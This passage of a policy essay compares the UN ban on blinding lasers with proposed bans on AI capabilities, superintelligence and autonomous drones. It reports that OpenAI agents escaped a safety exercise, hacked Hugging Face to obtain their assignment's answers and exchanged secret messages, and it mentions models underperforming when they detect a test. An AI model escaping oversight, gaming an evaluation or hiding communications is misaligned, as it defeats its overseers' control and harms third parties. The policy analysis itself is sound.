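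Later accusations have mostly been against China. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers from the Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. The US Navy accused a Chinese destroyer of aiming a laser at a patrol aircraft near Guam in 2020, and Australia made a similar complaint about a Chinese warship in 2022. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said a Chinese vessel had temporarily blinded sailors on the bridge of one of its ships. Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at an aircraft over the Red Sea in 2025, and that November Britain said the Russian ship Yantar had directed lasers at British pilots. China has rejected the accusations against it.

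None of these governments reported permanent blindness, and the protocol's rules on use apply only in armed conflict, so the incidents are not breaches. They do suggest the ban has done little to make aiming lasers at people unacceptable in peacetime. Witnesses can also mistake other lights for lasers. In March 2008 a Chinese warship shone an intense white beam at an American survey ship for half an hour and temporarily impaired the crew's sight. *Blinding weapons* concludes from the beam's colour that it probably came from a searchlight.

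The accusations from eastern Ukraine are more serious because they concern incidents during a war. In July 2016, three Ukrainian border guards near the town of Maryinka suffered eye injuries while watching enemy positions through binoculars and monoculars. On 1 October 2018, another guard saw a yellow flash through binoculars and lost 80 percent of the function of his right eye. Ophthalmologists diagnosed a laser injury to the retina. Ukraine's border service counted this as the seventh case since 2014 in which Russian-led forces had used blinding lasers. It said five of the affected troops had recovered almost fully.

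The Kyiv Post, which reported several of these cases, wrote that the use of such weapons could be a war crime if independently confirmed. Proof that Russian-led forces had fired a laser would not be enough to confirm a breach of Protocol IV. Nobody has publicly identified the devices, which could have been ordinary rangefinders. The guards in the best-described cases were also looking through magnifying optics, which raises the most disputed question about the protocol's text.

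### Two disputes over the text

The dispute about binoculars began as soon as states adopted the protocol. In November 1995 the European Parliament complained of loopholes for weapons that target optical systems, and much of the argument since has been about Article 3, which exempts incidental blinding.

On a literal reading, Article 1 does not prohibit a laser designed solely to blind people using magnifying optics. Doswald-Beck and Peters are right that Article 3 does not excuse blinding a soldier through binoculars, but Article 3 only provides exemptions from the ban, so reading it narrowly does not extend the ban to such a laser.

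The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. A laser that can blind someone through binoculars at several kilometres can also blind the naked eye at a shorter distance, so a government might struggle to show that blinding the naked eye was not part of the design. Doswald-Beck also points out that the Pentagon gave up its rifle-mounted laser even though the text arguably allowed it. She found it hard to imagine that governments so worried about accidents with rangefinders would introduce lasers much more dangerous to the eyes.

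That prediction was too optimistic. Wolbarsht noted in 1997 that no treaty restricted the use of lasers as electronic countermeasures, and thought it safe to assume that armies were developing them to attack sensors. A US Air Force manager confirmed to Haystead that the Air Force was still pursuing optical countermeasures in classified programmes.

The other dispute was over W. Hays Parks's view that the protocol banned only mass blinding, which Perry rejected in a letter of 8 May 1996. Parks had set out this view in a memorandum signed on behalf of the Army's chief legal officer, so it carried more weight than a private opinion. He also wrote that the conference had not found that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser causes unnecessary suffering. Leahy and Evans called the memorandum's account of the negotiations "creative and inaccurate".

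Perry's reading is clearly better. Article 1 does not mention how many people a weapon blinds, and a soldier normally aims a rifle-mounted laser at one person at a time. But his letter did not settle whether all deliberate blinding is illegal. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran had declared at the end of the negotiations that it was, and the American delegation objected to such statements. France said it would have preferred an explicit prohibition, which implies the protocol does not contain one.

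Perry also confirmed that the protocol allows research and production, but said his department had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". This policy went further than the treaty required, but a later defense secretary could have changed it. The restraint that campaigners attribute to Protocol IV therefore depended partly on a voluntary American decision.

### Whether the ban caused the restraint

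Mines Action Canada claims that the conclusion of Protocol IV halted the development of American and Chinese blinding lasers. But the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser eight days before the conference adopted the protocol and almost three years before the protocol entered into force. A legal obligation therefore cannot have ended the American programme, though the campaign and the negotiations may well have.

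John Gresham, an Army official who helped manage such equipment, told Haystead that the public stigma of laser weapons had led to the cancellation. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Pentagon had bowed to protests from human rights groups, but the same story also gave the Pentagon's other explanation, that the weapon was heavy and had little value.

Considerable evidence supports that explanation. The Army cancelled a laser for tanks and helicopters in 1983, and another helicopter system ended in 1986, when hardly any government supported a ban. The Air Force finished flight tests of a laser pod called Coronet Prince in 1989 and then ran out of money for more. Its manager told Haystead that eye safety rules had never influenced the programme. Campaigners also said in 1995 that the weapons had very limited military use, and Arkin later called their benefit "minor—and redundant", according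 to Drollette (2014). They had an interest in saying so, since it suggested that armies would give up little under a ban. But if they were right, the ban is weak evidence that a treaty can restrain a weapon that armies value.

Some officers wanted blinding lasers, or at least lasers that could blind, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders overruled them. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 of the rifle-mounted lasers in a programme worth $275 million. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat.

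Internal government records could show more clearly what the ban achieved. The best evidence would be a decision after 1995 in which officials judged a blinding laser useful but rejected it because of the protocol. If officials instead rejected one on cost or performance without mentioning the law, that would suggest the ban had little influence. If states outside the protocol avoided the weapon as consistently as its members did, legal obligation could not explain why, although Human Rights Watch suggests that the stigma may have influenced them too.

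Lasers have become much lighter and cheaper since 1995, so if weight had been the only obstacle to blinding lasers, some army should have returned to them by now. The armies that have said most about their laser programmes bought dazzlers instead, which is some evidence that the ban affected what they asked engineers to build. The US Army's decision to replace its blinding laser with a low-power detector also suggests this. But Crootof notes that dazzlers can often achieve the same military objective, so armies might have preferred them even without a ban.

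The most likely explanation is that weak demand made the ban possible, and the ban then made it politically harder to revive the weapon. Existing evidence is not enough to separate these effects with any confidence. Nor does it show that Protocol IV stopped a major army from using a weapon it thought would help it win.

### How similar autonomous weapons are

*Precedent for Preemption* identifies five concerns that critics raised about both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons:

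- **The Martens Clause.** Critics regarded both weapons as contrary to humanity and public conscience, blinding lasers because of the injury and autonomous weapons because a machine would decide whom to kill.
- **Danger to civilians.** Autonomous weapons might fail to tell civilians from soldiers, or to judge whether the harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain.
- **Proliferation.** In a 2015 open letter, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would need no costly materials and would reach the black market. The ICRC had told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.
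- **Unclear law.** States disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding lasers, but they accepted that a specific rule would remove the doubt.
- **Legitimate technology.** States wanted to protect rangefinders and other useful lasers, and managed to do so. The memorandum argues that a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise spare self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones.

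The parallel is weakest on civilians. Several statements the memorandum quotes came from a conference mainly about landmines, and according to its own footnote, Mexico was talking about both mines and lasers. Denmark's call for stricter provisions to protect civilians was probably about mines too. The main complaint against blinding lasers was their effect on soldiers. The forecast about price had also not come true by 1995, when the Army expected to pay at least $85,000 for each rifle-mounted laser, though the ICRC was thinking of mass production.

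The memorandum acknowledges that autonomous weapons are a broad class, while blinding lasers are a single type of weapon. Autonomous weapons might also transform warfare, which blinding lasers would not have done, and could start an arms race. The memorandum concludes that this makes a ban more urgent.

Crootof objects that this confuses the need for a ban with states' willingness to accept one. She combines her list of predictors with Watts's to get twelve conditions that favour a successful ban. Only one, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons can work where people could not survive or react in time, so they have no full substitute. They need not cause unusual injuries, and their users may be able to aim them only at lawful targets. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously, and states had not agreed on what to prohibit.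 By contrast, states knew exactly what they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers, and they gave up little.

Crootof considers a ban on the whole class of autonomous weapons, and the best reply to her is that a ban could be narrower. Protocol IV banned only a small group of lasers, leaving out some that can blind, and armies kept the uses they cared about. A protocol against autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC favours, could be similarly narrow. It would not cover missile defences, and armies could still attack soldiers with weapons under human control. Such a ban would do better than a ban on the whole class on at least two of Crootof's conditions, a clear scope and the availability of other means.

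Whether Crootof's conditions are met can also change during a campaign. In January 1995 the United States opposed any laser protocol and its Army was preparing to buy the weapon, but by October it had dropped both its opposition and the planned purchase. A ban can succeed without meeting every condition. Violations of Protocol IV are hard to identify, yet Crootof calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon.

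This reply shows that a narrow ban is conceivable, but not that the states that matter would accept one. The United States could change its position quickly in 1995 because few senior officers thought they were losing anything important. Armies would lose more from a ban on targeting people, since it would rule out drones that hunt for soldiers after jamming cuts their radio links. So far governments have behaved much as Crootof expected. The 2015 memorandum called for a negotiating mandate in December 2016 and a protocol within one or two years after that. Ten years later, the CCW's parties still could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

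## What an AI capability ban would prohibit

When states banned blinding lasers, they could describe a physical device and what it was designed to do. A ban on AI capabilities has no such device to describe, so its drafters have to choose what to forbid. They can forbid a use, such as letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon; an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or building better AI, however the system is used; or an input, usually training above a set amount of computation. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 combine all three, and the broadest would probably outlaw models that companies already run.

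### Uses, abilities and inputs

A ban on a use is closest to existing weapons law. It would leave the technology itself legal, so an army could use a model to summarise intelligence reports but not in launch decisions. But such a ban works only on people who decide to do what it forbids. In an incident made public in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a safety exercise. They hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). No person had chosen to attack Hugging Face, so it would have been unclear who had broken a ban on using AI for hacking.

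A ban on the ability would have applied to those agents before they attacked anyone. It would also have applied to models that companies use to find security flaws in their own networks, because that takes the same skill. Someone would also have to test models for the ability. Passing a test shows that a model has it, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools.

An input such as training compute is easier to monitor than an ability. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used for training, would reach it in about 29 days. This assumes each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If a dangerous skill initially required that much computation and better methods halved the requirement, a developer could train a model with that skill on the same chips in about two weeks, using half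 the limit. A fixed limit therefore misses more models with dangerous skills as methods improve, unless someone keeps lowering it. It can also catch very large models that have no dangerous skill.

Some input bans are cruder. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence but opposes this approach. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament", since rivals abroad could keep building. It argues that a country can sensibly ban superintelligence even if other countries don't, but distinguishes superintelligence from the tools and resources needed to make it, which often have other uses.

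### Human control of nuclear launches

The narrowest proposal is to forbid AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to both governments' accounts. The statement had no definitions or means of verification, and either side could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

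A year later the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The non-binding resolution encourages states to study the risks together and calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep ultimate control in human hands. Russia and the United States, by then under President Donald Trump, voted against it.

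The United States may have disliked the UN process more than the principle that humans must make nuclear decisions, since its delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime" in a companion resolution on military AI in general. If so, agreement on the principle did not lead to agreement on even a non-binding text. At a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026, many participants repeated the principle. Russia opposed any binding measures on military AI, and the United States stayed away, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

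A launch ban could still be strictly preemptive, since no state is known to have built a system that decides on a nuclear launch by itself. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. But a rule about the final decision would not address much of what worries specialists. Klare mentions the danger that false or corrupted data will lead to a hasty launch. If AI software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch, the state has still complied with the ban because a human made the decision.

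### The main proposals

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a single demand, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft of the data-centre bill. The prohibition falls between a ban and a moratorium because it has no end date but could be lifted if both conditions were met. The statement does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented.

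The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, is broader and less definite. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The organisers offered examples but no fixed list, which probably made the call easier to sign, since signatories did not have to endorse any particular line. Some examples were uses, such as mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons, and others were abilities, such as copying itself without permission. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for.

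The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has published a much more detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It starts from the claim that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, or twenty times the limit. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models on that scale, but would let people keep using existing ones that are safe. It would ban research partly because a compute limit alone would become less effective as methods improved. No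 government has taken up the draft.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would write a capability ban into American law. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

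The most far-reaching part of the bill is about lesser systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Among the listed traits are the following abilities:

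- to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- to deceive humans
- to modify its own functions

The last three traits come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some of these traits are much more specific than others. A laboratory can test fairly directly whether a model helps with a weapon design, but "deceive humans" could cover anything from a model that hides its plans from its developer to one that bluffs at poker.

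The bill had not passed by December 2026 and had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, though the sponsors can reintroduce it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans, but he has not yet specified what it would prohibit. When asked how the ban would work, he referred back to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

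Britain has a similar bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI wrote the bill, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists its aims as prohibiting superintelligence, monitoring and restricting its precursors, and starting international negotiations. Sobel has also proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, as described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment would not ban anything, but it also defines superintelligence.

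These texts define the same word rather differently. The table lists their definitions and applies each to one hypothetical model that does most desk work as well as a human expert but shows no sign of escaping control.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Covers the imaginary model? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
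| MIRI's draft treaty | AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" | No, though the compute limit might stop its training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsors' summary | AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Probably |
| UK bill | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or displace the human authorities | Not for its skill alone |
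| UK amendment | AI that can, by itself, compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Not for its skill alone |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, uses the word "match." Press reports described the bill as banning AI that exceeds human ability, which is a much higher bar. A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is closer to what many researchers call artificial general intelligence, and some would say the best models of late 2026 already qualify.

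The two British definitions are based on what a system could do to a government. They describe the danger more directly, but a regulator would find them harder to apply. Nobody can fully test whether a model could displace the British state, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion and planning. In practice, the list of precursors would mostly determine which systems were banned.

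Other AI commitments prohibit nothing. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could build a system with all six of the American bill's traits without breaking its promises. The testing could still be useful to a later capability ban, which can't work without agreed tests.

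### A skill nobody designed

Protocol IV prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their ...", to blind people permanently. Would the same wording work for AI? Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model on scientific papers and computer code, to sell as an assistant for researchers. Testers then discover that it can guide a person with no laboratory experience through making a dangerous virus. Nobody at the company wanted this or trained the model for it.

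"Combat" is the easiest part of the phrase to fix. The model has no combat function, so a drafter would write "function" instead. The words "sole" and "one of" don't help, because this company never wanted the model to have the harmful function at all.

The main obstacle is the phrase "specifically designed". Engineers who build a laser choose its wavelength and power, and those choices are evidence of its intended use. The AI company's engineers chose the training data and which tasks to reward, but the model learned the skill from material that has many innocent uses. Their design documents would truthfully show that they meant to build a research assistant. If the treaty also copied Protocol IV's exemption for incidental effects, the company could argue that the skill was incidental and the model was legal.

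A rule about purpose would also discourage testing, because a company that found the skill in a test and sold the model anyway might have trouble claiming that the skill was an accident, while one that never tested for it could honestly say so.

The American bill avoids this by covering systems based on what they can do. It applies to any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The CCW experts' definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on capability. The modification wording matters for AI because developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the underlying skill in place, and further training can remove the refusals. But "easily" needs a measure, such as the money or expert time required for the modification. Otherwise companies would not know which models were legal.

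If the law tested only for ability, the company in the example would break it as soon as its model acquired the skill, possibly weeks before anyone could have known. Criminal law usually requires some fault, and the American bill, according to Reason, punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prosecutor would then have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, so the case would again depend on what people at the company knew.

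Attaching the prohibition to things the developer controls would be fairer and probably more effective. A clause might read: "No one may release, transfer or continue to train a model that passes the agreed test for this skill, whatever the model's purpose. No one may train a model with more than the agreed number of operations without running the test at fixed intervals." The ban would depend on the model's ability, and the compute limit would only determine who has to test. A company that found the skill would have to remove it or shut the model down, and skipping a required test would itself be a breach.

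This clause depends on a reliable test. A model with the banned capability may fail to show it because the testers were unskilled, or because the model detected the test and performed below its ability. Small models would not have to be tested. Vaccine laboratories might need an exemption, and a company could then claim to be serving them, which would reopen arguments about purpose. Unlike Protocol IV's wording, though, the clause does cover the model in the example.

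### Whether the ban would come in time

The three thresholds for a preemptive ban have to be redefined for AI. Development means that a model with the ability exists. Fielding means that someone has started using the model, even if only inside the company that built it. Use in battle corresponds to the first time the ability causes serious harm. Many of these abilities appear without anyone designing them, so a developer may cross the first threshold without noticing.

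The best evidence on AI that builds better AI comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how much coding agents speed up its own research. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

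These figures are OpenAI's own estimates and cover tasks that its staff handed to agents, so they don't show how well agents would do the work that researchers keep for themselves. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development", which is consistent with agents failing more than half of the tasks in both groups.

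Whether a ban would still be preemptive therefore depends on how it defines the prohibited capability. A ban on AI that fully automates AI research would come before development, as far as is publicly known. A ban on AI that can "greatly accelerate" such research would very likely come after both development and fielding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports. A law with prison sentences should not depend on whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

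A ban on the other listed abilities would also mostly come late. OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The same announcement cites the creation of new viruses with AI as a sign that AI could help to make biological weapons. That evidence is weaker, because in the best-known case, from 2025, researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, which is far from a weapon that works on people. Superintelligence, as strictly defined in MIRI's draft or the 2025 statement, does not exist yet, so a ban on it alone would be preemptive by all three tests.

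Reason's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models and make possessing one a crime. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, and either one would be enough to make a system illegal.

According to Roll Call, Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. This doesn't answer the objection, which concerns only the most capable general-purpose models. The sponsors' summary contains a better answer. The new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence but only the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a company could make an existing model comply instead of deleting it. That is workable if engineers can reliably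 remove an ability. If they can only train the model to refuse, the wording about easy modification would probably still cover the model.

The sponsors could also accept the objection and say they intended to take some current models out of service, since they describe current models as already too powerful to control. But the ban would then no longer be preemptive, and the companies' customers would lose tools they rely on. ControlAI's approach, which prohibits superintelligence and restricts its precursors, would avoid some of these problems because a restriction can allow a model for one purpose and forbid it for another.

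To keep the ban preemptive, drafters would have to set the threshold above what models can do now, and models may not stay below it for long. The success rate of OpenAI's models on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Even the unusually quick laser protocol took twice that long to go from first expert discussion to adoption.

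## Military utility

Military utility is what a weapon adds to a force's existing means after the enemy has responded. This is narrower than effectiveness, which scholars of past bans focus on.

A very destructive weapon may therefore have little utility. Human Rights Watch cites medical experts who estimated in 1990 that lasers would damage the sight of a quarter to a half of soldiers fighting without eye protection, far more than field hospitals could treat. To estimate the lasers' utility from that figure, a planner would have to subtract the harm guns and missiles could already do to the same soldiers, then allow for goggles, smoke and enemy lasers.

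A government may also support a ban to keep a weapon away from others. According to Peters, the Pentagon believed in the mid-1990s that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to turn commercial lasers into weapons. The Marine Corps feared that enemy lasers would stop its troops from using binoculars or even looking towards the enemy. The more useful a weapon is, the more a government often wants both to keep it and to deny it to rivals, so governments tend to want their rivals to give up a powerful weapon first. Blinding lasers were unusual because American forces apparently had little to gain from them but, given their heavy dependence on optics, a good deal to fear.

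### What a blinding laser added

A laser beam travels in a straight line, so the operator has to see the target and, unlike an artillery crew, can't hit soldiers behind a hill. Smoke and dust weaken or reflect the beam, as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in a manual, and armies already used smoke to hide from ordinary gunners.

The laser operator also could not tell whether the weapon had worked. A rifleman or missile crew can usually see a hit, but a soldier who has just been blinded may look much like one taking cover. After a miss, the operator would not know how far off the beam had been or in which direction, so could not correct the aim. A commander who needed to silence an enemy position would probably have had to shell it anyway.

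Meanwhile the alternatives to lasers were improving. The 1991 Gulf War had shown how good American guns and aiming systems were, and the Pentagon was developing several long-range weapons that could find and destroy a tank instead of blinding its gunner. After many interviews with people in the laser programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that lasers would make only a minor contribution in a large conventional war.

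Supporters had a better case for small wars and peacekeeping, where troops want to use as little force as possible. Brigadier General Jack Nix of the US Army Infantry School thought many American lasers would be "ideal for these missions". An Air Force laboratory reported that its lasers had helped troops covering the UN withdrawal from Somalia in 1995 tell looters and children from armed men at a safe distance. The visible beam also frightened people off, because they expected a shot to follow. But neither effect required blinding anyone. To work against a sniper, a laser apparently had to line up exactly with the sniper's scope, and in a city the beam could bounce off a window into a civilian's eyes.

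According to Human Rights Watch, the Army's lawyers wrote in their 1994 review of the rifle-mounted laser that soldiers would use it only at ranges where other lawful weapons could also blind or kill the enemy. The lawyers were defending the laser's legality, but their argument also implies that the Army had a substitute at every range where soldiers would use it.

Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding, but he was defending a decision that had already been made. Perry, however, had also found little support for the weapon among senior officers. Army studies from 1981 and 1983 had concluded the opposite, that lasers would be "highly effective force multipliers", letting a force fight as if it were larger. Lasers did offer one real advantage, because a blinded soldier never returns to duty, whereas about half of all wounded soldiers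 do so within fifty days.

The studies and Lodal may both have been right. Judging by its title, the 1981 study was about Soviet lasers, so it may mainly have measured the danger to American troops. Both studies were written when the Army expected to fight a much larger Soviet force in Europe. By 1995 the Soviet Union was gone and the substitutes for the laser were better, so the laser had probably become less useful even though it had improved.

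### What forces have fielded in Ukraine

The use of autonomous weapons, by contrast, has grown. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reported that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale in June 2025. AI drones were common a year later. According to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), AI targeting spread to short-range explosive drones during 2025 and, in spring 2026, to the larger fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys as far as 150 miles behind the front.

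The best-documented example is the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine launched over 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in about three months, or more than 100 a day, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Both figures come from a single unnamed defence source. Hornets are also a small share of the drones used in the war, in which the two sides launch thousands a day. Pilots still flew most of the drones in June 2026, according to *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

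"AI drone" covers several functions, and most of them leave the choice of target to a person:

- **Navigation.** The drone compares what its camera sees with stored satellite images to work out where it is when jamming has disrupted satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes how this works. In December 2026 a Ukrainian brigade tested AI navigation for a ground robot in combat, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).
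- **Terminal guidance.** A person picks the target, and the drone follows it for the last stretch even if the radio link fails. Ukraine used this in June 2025, when 117 drones attacked Russian bomber bases, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*.
- **Target recognition.** Software marks objects in the video that look like military equipment. It may only advise the pilot, or it may steer the weapon.
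- **Independent attack.** The drone searches an area, chooses a target and strikes it without asking anyone.

Only the last of these clearly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the evidence for it is the thinnest. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, and concludes that no force had yet fielded a weapon that does all of this reliably. One developer said both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely. In September, McAuliffe (2026) agreed in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that full autonomy had not arrived, but thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years.

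More recent reports suggest that weapons that attack independently will soon be widely fielded. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets by itself, but nobody has said publicly how often a person approves the target first. A ban on independent attack would now come after such weapons were developed, and perhaps only just before they were widely fielded.

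### Jamming, manpower and speed

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers by live video over a radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the drone usually misses. Both sides also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break. A drone on a fixed route needs no link, but it can't follow a moving truck. Terminal guidance avoids most of these problems, so the substitutes don't fully replace it.

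The best available estimate of how much autonomy adds comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The report found that autonomous navigation, including the last approach to the target, raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

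These figures are consistent with each other. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average, which is five to ten at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. But the figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who want the technology to look good. A "hit" also meant landing within a reasonable radius, not at an exact point. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although its ranges imply anything from a 3.5-fold to an eightfold improvement.

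Guidance modules are very cost-effective even on the most cautious estimate of their performance. The cheapest version of one Ukrainian module costs $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). If it raised the hit rate only from 20 to 70 percent, it would lower the cost per hit for any drone that cost more than $60 without it. The cheapest module may not perform that well, but it could do much worse and still pay for itself.

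Ukraine also has too few soldiers. It is fighting a larger army, and its commanders told CSIS that their main aim was to take people out of direct combat. Remote control partly achieves this. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, but people steered every machine from a distance. Autonomy would let one person run several machines. It also shortens training, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Crews can also launch from further back, which matters because Russia prioritizes killing drone pilots.

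The argument from speed is more about the future. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Strategist that software for analysing battlefield video detects about 70 percent of enemy equipment, in around 2.2 seconds per target. In NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, he said deciding faster than the enemy was "about our survival". Ukraine's principle is that a person takes part in every combat decision, but Tsvok expects that people could eventually slow the system down. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

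If speed turns out to decide engagements, an army can wait for human approval without putting itself at a disadvantage only while its enemy also waits. Once one side stops waiting, the other has a strong reason to stop too, even if both would have preferred to keep human approval.

### Missed targets and wrong ones

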